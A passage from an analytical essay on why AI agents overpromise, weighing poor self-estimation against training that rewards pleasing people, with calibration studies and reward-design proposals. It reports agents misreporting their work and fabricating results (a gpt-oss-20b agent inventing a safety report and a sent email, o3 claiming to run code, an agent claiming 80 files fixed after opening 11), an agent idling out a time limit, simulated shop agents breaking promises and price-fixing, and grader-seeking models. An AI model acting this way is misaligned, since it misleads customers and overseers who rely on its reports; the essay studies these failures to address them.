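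An agent that grows more confident as it fails would keep telling a customer that everything is on track. In *ResearchGym* (2026), for example, an agent trying to improve a machine-learning method wrote "Pipeline is in strong state" without having compared its method with the existing one it was supposed to beat. Its method was scoring about 17, and the existing one scored 3,395.

### The 77% and the 22%

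Kaddour and colleagues tested three models on 100 harder software repairs. One agent did each repair, and a separate agent running on the same model made the estimates. Before the repair, the estimating agent could read the project's files but not run or change anything. During the repair, it judged the other agent's progress, and afterwards it reviewed the finished work. In one version of the review, it had to look for bugs before giving its estimate.

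| Model | Actual success | Estimate before | Three-quarters through | After | After looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 47% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 67% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 17% | 61% | 47% |

The only average estimate below the actual success rate is Claude's, three-quarters of the way through. Discrimination, or how well the estimates separated successes from failures, was poor throughout. Before the work it was 0.62 for GPT, 0.53 for Gemini and 0.64 for Claude, and it was slightly lower for all three in the ordinary review afterwards. With only 100 tasks, these differences could be due to chance, but seeing the finished repair did not help much. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a repair that looks plausible reassures the reviewer. In one case, the agent estimated a 45% chance of success beforehand because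 it might not find the exact setting it needed, then raised its estimate to 82% after reading a tidy repair that failed.

Confidence fell during most of the GPT and Claude runs, but rose for the Sonnet models that Barkan and colleagues tested. The two studies used different tasks, models and judges. An agent prompted to look for signs of confusion in another agent's half-finished work may be more critical than an agent judging its own work partway through. The drop in confidence was also of little use as a warning, because it was about as large on successful runs as on failed ones.

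Asking a second model wouldn't have helped much either. In 87% of cases, all three models made the same prediction before the work began about whether a repair would succeed, and only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

Newer models still overestimate themselves. *OWE-Bench* (2026) gave agents long engineering jobs and let them test their work on practice cases before scoring it on hidden ones. After each run, the model that had done the work read the log and forecast the hidden score. The models were told in the prompt that the hidden cases differed from the practice ones. Every model's average forecast was still too high, with errors ranging from 13 points for Beam 1.0 to 40 for Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

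Small models seem to be worse at judging their own abilities. In *Blind Spots* (2026), models estimated their chances of succeeding at command-line tasks. On the easier of two task sets, GLM-5.2 was overconfident by 13 points and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B by 38. On the harder set, the models lowered their estimates, but by less than their success rates fell.

A customer also needs to know whether a particular attempt will work. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) tests whether two small agents can predict this while doing simulated household chores. Their confidence in the first few steps separated easy chores from hard ones with an AUROC of about 0.83, where 0.5 is chance. For repeated attempts at the same chore, the AUROC for separating successes from failures was 0.61 for one agent and 0.46 for the other. An agent with this weakness might be right that refunds are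 usually easy but still fail to predict when a particular refund will go wrong.

### How long it will take

Many commitments include a time, so the agent must also estimate how long its work will take. A language model has little information for this estimate. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026) explains that the model has learned from its training text how long tasks take people, and that the scaffold can give it the current time. But the model can't observe its own speed, which depends on the hardware, the network and how busy the provider's servers are.

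Garikaparthi asked four models how many seconds they would need for each of 68 short tasks. GPT-5's median estimate was about six times the actual time and GPT-4o's was nearly four times. Two small open models guessed too low, and their guesses had no clear relation to the real times. GPT-5 was also asked which of two tasks would take longer. On 11 pairs where the harder-looking task was quicker, it got only 2 right, apparently because it judged by how hard the tasks sounded.

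*AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) repeated the test with recent agents and longer tasks. The 222 tasks included programming, web research and office work. Each agent predicted how long it would take on each task, then did the task in a separate session with no time limit.

| Agent | Median forecast | Median actual time | Forecasts that were too high | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
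| Fable 5.1 | 15 min | 13 min | 63% | 2.6 times |
| GPT-6 Astra | 15 min | 10 min | 66% | 2.9 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 15 min | 6 min | 83% | 3.8 times |

People usually underestimate how long their own tasks will take, which psychologists call the planning fallacy. These agents mostly overestimated, which is safer when making a promise because customers rarely complain that something is early. But more than a third of Fable 5.1's forecasts were not too high, and in those cases a promise with no extra time added would often have been late. Individual forecasts were also further off than the medians suggest. With a typical error of 2.6 times, a job forecast at 15 minutes could easily take six minutes or forty.

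An agent can be bad at forecasting and still keep to a time it is given. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked agents to work for a set period, GPT-6 Astra finished within 5% of it in 63% of runs, compared with 4% for Fable 5.1. However, Astra did not always work for the whole period. In 14 of the 158 runs that the researchers could classify, it appeared to finish and then slept until the time was up.

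Agents tend to underestimate the resources they will need, although they overestimate how many minutes they will take. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) stopped five models after each step of a task and asked what further resources they would need to finish. The models could give a range or declare the task impossible. In three of the four settings, the resource was mainly the text the model had to generate. In the fourth, a simulated warehouse, the resources were money, weeks and storage space. Every model guessed too low more often than too high in every setting. Perhaps the models overestimate minutes because they have read about how long people take, and have read little about the resources an agent's work requires, but neither study tests this.

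The models were also slow to predict failure. On runs that eventually failed, they still rated the task feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. Their estimates dropped sharply only in the last fifth of the run. A shop's agent that behaved this way would not warn a customer about a delivery due by 3 pm on Thursday until that afternoon.

When an agent runs a shop, though, its own working time is often the smallest part of the wait. The heater's arrival depends on the supplier and the courier, and an agent that judged its own abilities perfectly still wouldn't know their schedules. Claudius gave more realistic delivery times once Anthropic made it look them up before answering.

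### A rule from robotics

Robotics researchers dealt with a similar problem by using a separate program, rather than the language model, to estimate what the robot could do. *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (2022) describes SayCan, a method for robots that follow instructions in everyday language. The robot has a fixed list of skills it has already practised, such as picking up a sponge. The language model scores how useful each skill would be as the next step. The separate program, called a value function, learned from the robot's practice and scores how likely each skill is to work from where the robot is. The robot multiplies the two scores and carries out the skill with the highest product.

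Suppose someone spills a drink. The language model might rate the usefulness of fetching a vacuum cleaner at 0.6 and fetching a sponge at 0.3. If the robot has a 5% chance of managing the vacuum cleaner and a 90% chance of managing the sponge, multiplying usefulness by chance of success gives 0.03 and 0.27, so the robot fetches the sponge. A skill that can't work scores zero however useful the model rates it, so an offer to deliver goods in person would have scored zero for Claudius.

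The rule ranks actions but doesn't show whether the best one is good enough to promise, so an agent that makes commitments also needs a threshold like the two-thirds above. It needs the second score too, but an office agent has no value function to supply one for "refund this customer by Friday". The SayCan paper raised the question of what could replace the value function outside robotics.

Later work on software agents has tried several substitutes, including the agent's record. Kaddour and colleagues fitted a formula to GPT's past estimates and results, which removed nearly all the error in the average level of its after-the-fact estimates. This kind of correction doesn't change how well GPT can tell its successes from its failures, so most of its corrected estimates would be near its 35% success rate. If GPT promised only tasks that it gave at least a two-thirds chance of success, it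 would promise almost none.

An agent's record may also have to be very specific to be a useful guide to its ability. In *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction*, Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2025) had models predict facts about people and things from tables of data. For GPT-4o-mini, only 19% of the variation in performance was between datasets, and the rest was between different questions about the same dataset. If a shop's agents vary in the same way, a good record on refunds may reveal little about how well they handle exchanges.

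Another substitute is to act on the agent's own warnings. Lin and colleagues calculated what would happen if the scaffold stopped a run as soon as the model reported that the task was impossible. This would save 28% to 64% of the text generated on failed runs and lower the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. So although the warnings came late, they were usually right. Developers can also reward a model during training for accurate confidence.

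### Whether the stated number drives the promise

The evidence for the first prediction is strong, but the second, that agents choose sensibly given their estimates, is less certain. Wang and colleagues gave ten models difficult questions and let them either answer or abstain. A correct answer earned one point, and the penalty for a wrong one ranged from 0.1 to 100 points. The models should have abstained more often as the penalty rose, but they kept answering almost everything, even when their stated confidence was well below the threshold for answering. Telling them to use their confidence in the decision made little difference. When the researchers applied the λ/(1 + λ) rule to the same stated confidence on the hardest exam, every model's score improved.

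Barkan and colleagues offered the models contracts that always had the same stakes, $1 either way, so their results don't show whether the models would be more careful when failure was more expensive. A shop's agent may be as likely to keep a promise of a working heater in January as a promise of a spare part, but failing to deliver the heater is much worse. If Wang and colleagues' result carries over to promises, better estimates alone won't make an agent more careful about the heater.

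The stated number also may not be a belief about success at all. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), models answered questions and rated their confidence, then later decided whether to give each answer to a user or say that they didn't know. The ratings predicted this decision better than they predicted whether the answer was right. In models whose probabilities for each possible answer were available, those probabilities predicted correctness better than the ratings did.

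If Kumaran's explanation is right, a model's estimate of 77% may partly reflect its readiness to commit. That readiness would produce both the estimate and the promise, so the estimate would not cause the promise. Barkan and colleagues took the match between stated probabilities and decisions as a sign that models report their confidence reliably, but the match fits Kumaran's explanation just as well. However, Kumaran's models rated answers they had already given, and confidence before a long task may work differently.

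### Body, tools and authority

Most of these experiments also test the wrong kind of inability. Barkan and colleagues and Kaddour and colleagues gave the working agents the tools for every task, so the agents failed only when a task was too hard. A support agent with no refund tool has no chance of paying a refund, and this is clear from its list of tools. Agents that overrate their chances on a difficult repair might still correctly answer "Can you issue refunds?" every time. Claudius offered to deliver goods in person even though it had read in its instructions that it was a digital agent.

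The view fits better when the outcome is uncertain, such as whether a supplier will deliver by Thursday or whether an agent can finish some research in two hours. When a task requires a body, tool or permission that the agent lacks, the agent needs to check whether it has what the task requires, and estimating the odds better would help little.

A deployed agent may also make a promise without first estimating whether it can keep it. The Happy Hour agent worked out that it could not afford its promises only after someone asked. In all the experiments, the agent is asked for an estimate, whereas a customer usually just asks for a refund or a discount.

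A defender of the view can reply that an agent may know what it is at the start of a job but forget this during a long run. *FutureSim* (2026) offers some indirect support. Its agents kept notes while forecasting world events over a long replay of the news. Some began to treat their old notes as settled facts, which led to overconfident mistakes. Claudius's episode could have developed in a similar way. Claudius had been making false statements since the afternoon before it offered to deliver goods. If those statements stayed in the record it read next, together they could have outweighed one accurate line in its instructions.

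This is plausible, but *FutureSim* is about forecasts of the news, and Anthropic does not know what triggered Claudius's behavior. The reply also applies only to agents that run for a long time. A support agent that starts afresh with each customer has had no time to forget what it is, so if it promises a refund in its second message, something else must have caused the promise.

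## The view that agents say yes to please

A rival explanation is that the agent knew enough to say no but committed anyway, because its training rewarded it for pleasing people and people like to hear yes. On this view, a support agent that promises a refund it can't issue is like a waiter who takes an order for fish, knowing the kitchen has run out, to avoid an awkward moment. The waiter's promise is insincere in Searle's sense because he doesn't intend to keep it.

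If agents say yes to please, the information that rules out a promise will often be available to them when they make it, and their errors will tend towards what the listener wants to hear. Better estimates would then do little good, because the agents would still say yes.

### A safety report that did not exist

The clearest evidence is an agent's written reasoning, which Andon Labs printed in the appendix to its safety report. The agent ran on gpt-oss-20b, a small reasoning model that OpenAI has released for anyone to download. Reasoning models write out their working before they reply.

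An Andon Labs employee asked the agent whether it had found the latest monthly safety inspection report, and suggested that it paste the text into the chat or send it by email. No such report existed. The agent noted in its reasoning that it had no file and no function for fetching one. It thought of asking where the document was, which would have been a good reply, but dropped the idea. It thought of saying that the report was attached, but noted that it couldn't attach anything. When it considered email, it wrote, "But we cannot send email. But we can say we did."

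The agent followed that plan in its reply. It gave a made-up link to a PDF, dated the inspection 31 July 2025, reported no fire hazards and claimed to have also sent the PDF to the employee's address.

This was a false report of a past act rather than a promise, but the reader relies on it in the same way, by waiting for the email. The agent had also considered a promise, reasoning that it would be fine to write "I'll send the PDF to your email" although it could not guarantee that it was sending anything. Misjudged odds can't explain this, because the agent had stated the right answer about email in its reasoning before it wrote the opposite.

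The agent was less clear about the rules. It considered whether its policy forbade invented data and decided that the policy did not. So it may have known exactly what it couldn't do but misunderstood what it was allowed to claim. Another agent running on the same model gave Andon Labs made-up names for four members of the shop's pricing team, though the shop had no such team. Just beforehand, it had reminded itself not to fabricate real names.

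GPT-5, a larger OpenAI model, defended a false claim for longer. When an employee called Axel asked how it was using Amazon, it described a script that filled a shopping cart through the company's account and stopped at the last button so that a person could approve the purchase. No such script existed. When Axel pointed this out, the agent replied that the script ran on a separate server, so it didn't appear in the list of tools. Asked for details, it gave a name, amz_cart_stager, and a list of inputs. Axel then raised the possibility of replacing its model or shutting it down, and asked whether it was completely sure. The agent neither confirmed the claim nor withdrew it. It offered to stop filling carts in advance, "to avoid confusion", and asked for someone to click the button to buy an Apple Watch.

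Andon Labs does not publish the agent's reasoning for this exchange, so the exchange is weaker evidence of what the agent knew. The company classes it as fabrication to please a customer, which fits the first answer better than the later ones. By the end, an admission would have pleased Axel, but the agent seems to have been protecting its earlier story.

The pattern is older than either model. OpenAI's o1-preview, released in 2024, could not look up web addresses. According to Futurism's *Scheming AI*, the model wrote in its reasoning for one answer that it "cannot retrieve actual URLs, so should format plausible ones".

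### Missing tools and blocked work

Because a few transcripts don't show how common the behavior is, researchers have given models tasks without the means to do them and looked at how often the models say they can't.

The research lab Transluce tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 and described the results in *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model* (2025). The model had no tool for running code, but it often told users that it had run some. In one case it gave a user a large number that it claimed to have tested and found prime. When the user pointed out that the number wasn't prime, the model blamed a copying error. In another case it claimed to have run the code on a 2021 MacBook Pro. Transluce found that OpenAI's reasoning models made such claims more often than OpenAI's other models, which suggests that something in the training of reasoning models encouraged them.

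Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3* guesses that training may have rewarded o3 for successful tool calls and mistakenly counted some fake calls as successes. The model would then have learned that describing a call can earn the same reward as making one.

OpenAI measured the problem in its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). In one test, it disabled the model's web browsing tool or caused the tool to return errors. In another, it set programming tasks with an obstacle the model could not remove, such as missing network access. In a third, it asked about a chart after removing the image. The table shows how often each model gave a deceptive answer, for example by making up a result.

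| Test | o3 | GPT-5 with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Broken browsing tool | 61% | 11% |
| Impossible programming task | 47% | 17% |
| Missing image | 87% | 9% |

A missing image is easy to notice, so poor self-knowledge is unlikely to explain o3's 87%. The model may have assumed that a question about a chart came with a chart. GPT-5 did much better after OpenAI rewarded it in training for reporting that it could not finish such tasks. But the tests resembled that training, and a shop's customers will ask for things that no test included.

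Programming agents have made similar claims in ordinary use. OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that its agent Codex sometimes reported finishing impossible tasks, such as changing code that did not exist. Nolan (2026) recounts this in *Advanced AI models are showing signs of laziness*, along with a story from the computer scientist Stuart Russell about a user who gave Anthropic's Claude Code 80 files to check and fix. The agent reported that all 80 were done but had opened only 11. This agent did have the tool it needed. It also had a record of which files it had opened, unless that record had dropped out of its memory during a long job. Nolan heard the story second-hand, so there is no way to tell whether that happened.

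Newer models still sometimes fail to mention problems they run into. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that the two models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of its alignment tests, but in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI substantially reduced these omissions by adding instructions to Codex. Instructions can't supply a missing file, so the models probably already had what they needed to report the problem but didn't do so unprompted.

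Some agents also hide what they have done. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents took steps clearly against their users' intentions, and in 25 of these the agents also acted deceptively. METR, which evaluates AI models, chose many of the cases because they were interesting, so the count doesn't show how common such behavior is. The count also doesn't concern promises to customers. But the cases make it harder to argue that every false statement by an agent is an honest mistake.

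### Whom the agent is pleasing

The two companies that know the vending agents best, Andon Labs and Anthropic, blame the agents' training. Andon Labs calls all its agents very sycophantic and says it is often obvious that their makers trained them to be helpful chatbots rather than to run a business. Practically every case of apparent deception it found involved inventing something to please a customer. Anthropic suspects that many of Claudius's problems had the same source. It says the models made business decisions like "a friend who just wants to be nice".

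The record of Seymour Cash, the chief executive agent, supports this diagnosis. Anthropic added Cash partly to stop Claudius from giving things away, and discounts fell by about 80%. But when Claudius asked to be lenient with a customer, Cash approved about eight requests for every one it refused. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Cash mostly heard from Claudius, not the customer, so a wish to please customers can't fully explain its approvals. Cash ran on the same model as Claudius and seems to have said yes to whoever was asking.

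Neither company put an otherwise identical model without helpfulness training in charge of the same shop, an experiment that would settle the matter. However, such a model might not follow instructions well enough to run the shop.

Under the proposed mechanism, people or other models grade a model's replies during training, and the model becomes more likely to write the kind that score well. Unless the grader checks the outbox, a false "I've emailed you the report" may score higher than "I can't send email," which looks like a failure. Aditya Singhal, an applied scientist at Amazon, told Nolan that human graders favored long answers because they looked more thorough. The same weakness can raise the score of a false claim of success.

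Suppose a grader gives 1 point to a reply that appears to do the job, 0.4 to an honest refusal and 0 to a false claim that it catches. If it catches a share *d* of false claims, a false claim scores 1 − *d* on average, which is more than an honest refusal whenever *d* is below 0.6. A grader that catches half of all false claims would therefore still train the model to make them. The model needn't know that a grader exists, because training reinforces whatever scored well.

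Some models may go further and try to satisfy the grader itself. Højmark and colleagues tested this idea in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI. They took versions of o3 from successive stages of a single run of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. The run included no safety training. They then taught each version that its grader wanted one thing while its users or developers wanted another. Later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones did, which suggests that reinforcement learning did more than make the models more skilled.

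The study did not involve promises, and the researchers had planted the beliefs about what the grader wanted. But it separates the customer from the grader, who are easy to confuse. A customer who needs a heater for a cold flat would rather hear no on Monday than wait at home for nothing on Thursday. If the agent says yes, a grader who reads only the conversation sees a satisfied customer. An agent trained to please that grader would disappoint the customer, because it was never trying to serve them.

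OpenAI has also observed models reasoning more about how they may be scored or overseen, which it calls "metagaming". The increase appeared in alignment and capability tests as well as in games. OpenAI notes that metagaming is not harmful in itself, and a model that reasons about its grader may still be honest.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic wants its models to make false promises, and both have published guidelines that cover the point. In Claude's constitution, published in January 2026, Anthropic holds the model to the standards of a good professional, including "doing what you say you'll do" and "being honest about what you did and didn't do". In its Model Spec, OpenAI tells its models to be "forthright with the user about its knowledge, confidence, capabilities, and actions". By either standard, the gpt-oss-20b agent should have written that it had no report and couldn't send email. If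 the view is right, the companies set the correct standards but rewarded some behavior that violates them.

### Promises the agent could have kept

An agent can also choose to break a promise it could keep. The best-known examples come from Vending-Bench, a simulation by Andon Labs. It gives a model $500 and a vending machine, and the model tries to make as much money as it can in one simulated year. In a second version, the Arena, several models run competing machines. The customers and suppliers are also simulated, so the broken promises harmed no real people.

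The business magazine Inc. reports that Claude Opus 4.6 offered a simulated customer a $3.50 refund, then thought it over and didn't pay. The model could afford the refund, since it finished its year with about $8,017. In its own review of the year, quoted by the fan site Claude World, it listed "Refund Avoidance" among its successes and credited the practice with saving hundreds of dollars. The offer may have been sincere when the model made it, because it seems to have decided against paying only afterwards, so a test covering only the moment of promising would have found nothing wrong.

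According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026), Claude Opus 5 made truces over prices with its competitors and broke 11 of them, compared with two for GPT and one for Kimi. These are awkward examples of wrongdoing, since a real truce of this kind would probably be illegal price-fixing and customers gain when one collapses. Refunds are a clearer example. Over six Arena runs, Opus 5 refunded its customers a total of $8.54, while GPT-5.6 Sol refunded $655 and still came first. In one run, Opus 5 reasoned that it could ignore refund emails because it saw no clear penalty for doing so. The same reasoning would apply just as well to a refund it had promised, although ignoring a request does not itself break a promise.

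Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports none of the lies and false refund promises that the company had seen from earlier Claude models. Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, though less often. It also made much less money, partly because it sent about thirty times as much as Opus 4.7 to fraudulent suppliers. When it turned down an unethical plan, it seemed to do so out of fear of the consequences. It declined one price-fixing deal as "risky and probably against the rules", whereas the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written about integrity. A model that keeps its word only because it expects a penalty may stop when it sees that there is none, as Opus 5 did with refunds.

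Less than two weeks later, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) described Claude Fable 5 as a step back towards the earlier models. Andon Labs thinks that models misbehave when training has rewarded misbehaviour, and that they justify what they do to avoid seeing themselves as bad. By September the company had tested three more models, as reported in *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). The balances below are averages over six solo runs.

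| Model | Final balance | Conduct that Andon Labs reported |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers; sold stock it had promised to withdraw |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Joined or proposed price cartels in all six Arena games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals; refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Rejected price-fixing about thirty times; lied to suppliers; refused refunds |

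GPT-6 Sol simply broke its promise when it sold stock it had said it would withdraw, because it could have left the goods unsold. But the most profitable model in the table was also the one that never lied, so models in the simulation did not have to choose between honesty and profit.

These agents look like the opposite of Claudius and the Happy Hour agent, which gave customers too much. Both groups may be serving whatever they take to be the measure of success. In an office chat that is the approval of the person typing, and in Vending-Bench it is the bank balance. But the instructions may matter more, since at least some of the Vending-Bench models had orders to do whatever it takes to maximize the balance. Opus 4.8 often recognized that it was in a simulation, and a model that thinks it is playing a game may bluff as a poker player does. The office agents also had a profit goal and still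 gave in to customers, but they were older models and people pressed them every day.

The difference affects what a deployer needs to fix. The gpt-oss-20b agent had no email tool, so a deployer could either add one or get the agent to say that it had none. Opus 4.6 had the money and the means to pay, so an extra tool would not have helped its customer.

### What the agent's reasoning can prove

The view that agents say yes to please relies on their written reasoning, which is uncertain evidence of why a model did something. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by adding hints to questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39% of the time. So an agent that never writes "I have no refund tool" may still have used that information.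 OpenAI also warns that reasoning about graders may stop appearing in readable form as training continues.

The gpt-oss-20b trace does show that the model had the sentence about email available when it wrote its reply, because a model reads its own reasoning as it writes. But this doesn't prove that a wish to please led the model to ignore that sentence.

A model can also lose access to its reasoning. Transluce pointed out that o3 couldn't see the reasoning behind its earlier replies in the same conversation. If a user asked how it had found a number, it had no record of how. It could admit this or make up an account, and a human programmer might have given an account involving a laptop. The same loss could explain some of GPT-5's persistence about the Amazon script, if its scaffold also discarded old reasoning.

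A more basic objection is that the agent may have no view about whether what it says is true. Language models learn to write from people, and people who are asked for a report email it, so "I've also sent the PDF" is a likely next sentence whether a person or a model is writing. On this account, nothing in the process of writing the sentence depends on whether it is true, so the agent is neither mistaken about its tools nor hiding the truth.

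Some fabrications are hard to explain as attempts to please. People were unlikely to believe o3's claim that it owned a MacBook, and o3 gained little if they did. In the AI Village, where agents pursue open-ended goals such as reducing poverty, four Claude models tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists in two weeks. AI Digest's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* reports that most of the emails contained errors, hallucinations or possibly lies. Only a few dozen reached anyone because the agents had made up most of the addresses, though an agent exaggerating to impress a charity would have a reason to get the address right.

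This objection works less well for gpt-oss-20b, which wrote down its limits and then planned around them. It also allows for an effect of training, since a model could write "I've sent it" purely out of habit, and the habit could be strong because graders liked it. Eagerness would then be a pattern in what the agent says, with no motive behind it. This definition is still useful because, as with Singh's public commitments, researchers can test for it without first settling whether a model has beliefs.

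### Telling ignorance from eagerness

Andon Labs now calls a false statement a lie only if the model had the true figure in its context window (the text it can see at that moment) or its reasoning shows that it made the figure up on purpose. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 was paying its supplier $1.35 for a soda. Thirteen steps later, it told a rival supplier that it was paying $1.00, a price it had asked for but not received. The rule excludes honest memory errors, which Andon Labs says are frequent.

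The first half of the rule favors the eagerness view too much as an explanation of why an agent made a promise. A model can be given information that doesn't affect what it writes, as happened with Claudius's instructions when it offered to deliver goods in person. An experiment could separate these cases by testing the same agent, with the same tools, in three ways. In the first, a tester asks, "Can you send email?" In the second, a customer asks for a report by email. In the third, the customer makes the same request after the scaffold has reminded the agent which tools it has. For an agent without an email tool, the results would mean the following.

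| Plain question | Customer's request | Request after a reminder | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | Promises | Declines | It didn't know |
| "No" | Promises | Declines | It knew but didn't check |
| "No" | Promises | Promises | It says yes regardless |

The middle row may be the most common. Andon Labs found that reminding its agents of the profit goal and asking them to consider whether a plan was feasible kept them on track despite a stream of exploitative requests. The Happy Hour agent calculated its losses once somebody asked, and OpenAI's added instructions made GPT-6.2 more open about obstacles. In each case, a prompt was enough to bring out something the agent could already work out or report. The gpt-oss-20b agent belongs in the bottom row because it had in effect reminded itself.

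Not checking could still be a form of eagerness to please, if the agent skips the check only when the answer might be unwelcome. A tester could find out by changing what the customer hopes to hear while keeping the agent's tools the same. One customer begs the agent to cancel an order, and another fears that the agent can already do so and hopes to hear that it can't. An ignorant or careless agent should make about as many mistakes with the first customer as with the second. An eager one would tell the first that it can cancel the order and the second that it can't.

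Repeating the test on versions of a model from successive stages of training, as Højmark and colleagues did with o3, would show whether training is the cause. If the model still answers the plain question accurately but makes more false promises to customers, the training has taught it to say yes. A rise in both kinds of error would instead suggest poor self-knowledge. Asking the model afterwards is less reliable, since Meta's support agent readily confessed when Fisk Bennett suggested the answer. However, OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an attempt to train models to report their own shortcuts.

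## Training agents to promise only what they can do

If agents promise too much because they misjudge their abilities, developers should train them to make better estimates, and if agents say yes to please, stop rewarding them for it. Researchers have tried both, but mostly with quiz questions, maths problems and tool-use exercises rather than promises to customers.

### Scoring confidence as well as success

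Reinforcement learning for reasoning models usually gives a correct answer 1 point and a wrong answer 0. A lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer, so the model gains nothing by noticing that it is guessing. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model state its confidence along with each answer and subtracted a penalty for inaccurate confidence:

reward = *c* − (*q* − *c*)²

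Here *c* is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and *q* is the stated confidence, from 0 to 1. The squared gap is called the Brier score. If a shop's agent were trained this way on refunds, its rewards would look like this:

| Stated confidence | Refund goes through | Refund fails |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1 − 0.05² = 0.9975 | 0 − 0.95² = −0.9025 |
| 30% | 1 − 0.70² = 0.51 | 0 − 0.30² = −0.09 |

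When the agent fails at something, it loses ten times as many points if it sounded confident as it does if it sounded doubtful. But it can't do well by always sounding doubtful, because it loses almost half a point when it doubts a refund that then goes through.

Damani and colleagues prove that this reward encourages both honesty and success. If the true chance of success is *p* and the agent states a confidence of *q*, the average reward is *p*² − (*q* − *p*)². For a given *p*, the reward is highest only when the stated confidence equals the true chance, and that maximum, *p*², grows as the agent gets better at the task. If a refund has a 60% chance of going through, an agent that states 60% confidence averages 0.36 points and one that states 95% averages 0.24.

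However, a logarithmic penalty, which is also common in forecasting, can score deliberate failure above an honest attempt. An agent that knowingly gave a wrong answer and reported zero confidence would score 0, while one that honestly reported a 50% chance of being right would average −0.19.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, on 20,000 questions with accompanying passages. For two-thirds of the questions, they had removed one or both of the passages needed to answer. After ordinary training, which rewarded only correctness, the gap between the model's stated confidence and its actual accuracy averaged 37 points. With the new reward, the gap was 3 points and accuracy hardly changed. Discrimination also improved, from 0.50 (no better than chance) to 0.69. *RL-ARC* (2026) builds on the same reward and also uses the confidence a model expresses while reasoning.

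The reward narrowed the gap more than instructions did. When the researchers told the conventionally trained model to analyse its uncertainty, the gap fell only from 37 points to 34. Kaddour and colleagues got a larger effect by prompting agents to look for bugs. For GPT-5.2-Codex, however, the prompt lowered confidence about equally on successful and failed repairs, so it didn't help the agent tell which repairs to doubt.

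On six other sets of questions, the gap was 40 points before training, 46 after ordinary training and 21 after training with the new reward. An agent that is overconfident by 21 points would still make many promises it should not. If it estimated an 80% chance of success, the true chance could be about 60%, below the two-thirds that the shop in the earlier example needed to make a promise worthwhile.

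Promises are also harder to score than answers. The model stated its confidence after answering, and the researchers could check the answer at once. An agent makes a promise before doing the work. If it promises on Monday that the heater will arrive on Thursday, developers would have to wait until Thursday to score the promise or simulate the outcome.

Another problem is that this reward depends on the agent's stated confidence, not on its decision to promise. Wang and colleagues' models often acted against their stated confidence, so an agent could estimate a 40% chance that a refund will go out tonight and still promise the customer that it will.

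### A price for broken promises

Developers can instead reward an agent's decision about whether to make a promise. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) argues that the usual way of grading language models teaches them to bluff. If a correct answer earns 1 point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0, a guess with any chance of being right scores higher on average than "I don't know". The paper examines ten popular tests and finds that nine give no credit for "I don't know".

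Its remedy is to put a confidence threshold *t* in the instructions and deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each error. An answer with a chance *p* of being right then scores *p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) on average, which is positive only when *p* is above *t*. A threshold of 75% requires a penalty of 3 points, and 90% requires 9. This is the earlier λ/(1 + λ) rule solved for the penalty, so the shop with a two-thirds threshold should set the penalty at 2.

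The table applies the rule to four promises. The last three columns show the average score for making each promise, and declining always scores 0.

| Promise | Chance of keeping it | No penalty | Penalty of 2 | Penalty of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book a courier | 95% | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Deliver by Thursday | 80% | 0.80 | 0.40 | −1.00 |
| Find a rare spare part | 40% | 0.40 | −0.80 | −5.00 |
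| Refund without a refund tool | 0% | 0 | −2.00 | −9.00 |

With no penalty, the agent does best by promising the first three. With a penalty of 2, it should promise only the courier and the delivery, and with a penalty of 9, only the courier.

The last row matters most for promises that are impossible from the start. Without a penalty, a false promise of a refund scores the same as an honest refusal, so training doesn't favor the refusal. If the grader sometimes misses that no refund was paid, the false promise scores higher on average. With a penalty of 2 and a grader that catches a share *d* of false promises, a false promise scores an average of (1 − *d*) − 2*d*, or 1 − 3*d*. An honest refusal then scores higher if the grader catches more than a third of false promises.

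Putting the threshold in the instructions would also let each deployer set its own, so the same model could be stricter in a pharmacy than in a gift shop. But the paper proposes this mainly as a change to tests, and Wang and colleagues' models hardly became more careful when the stated penalty rose. A model would probably need training with many different thresholds before it followed them.

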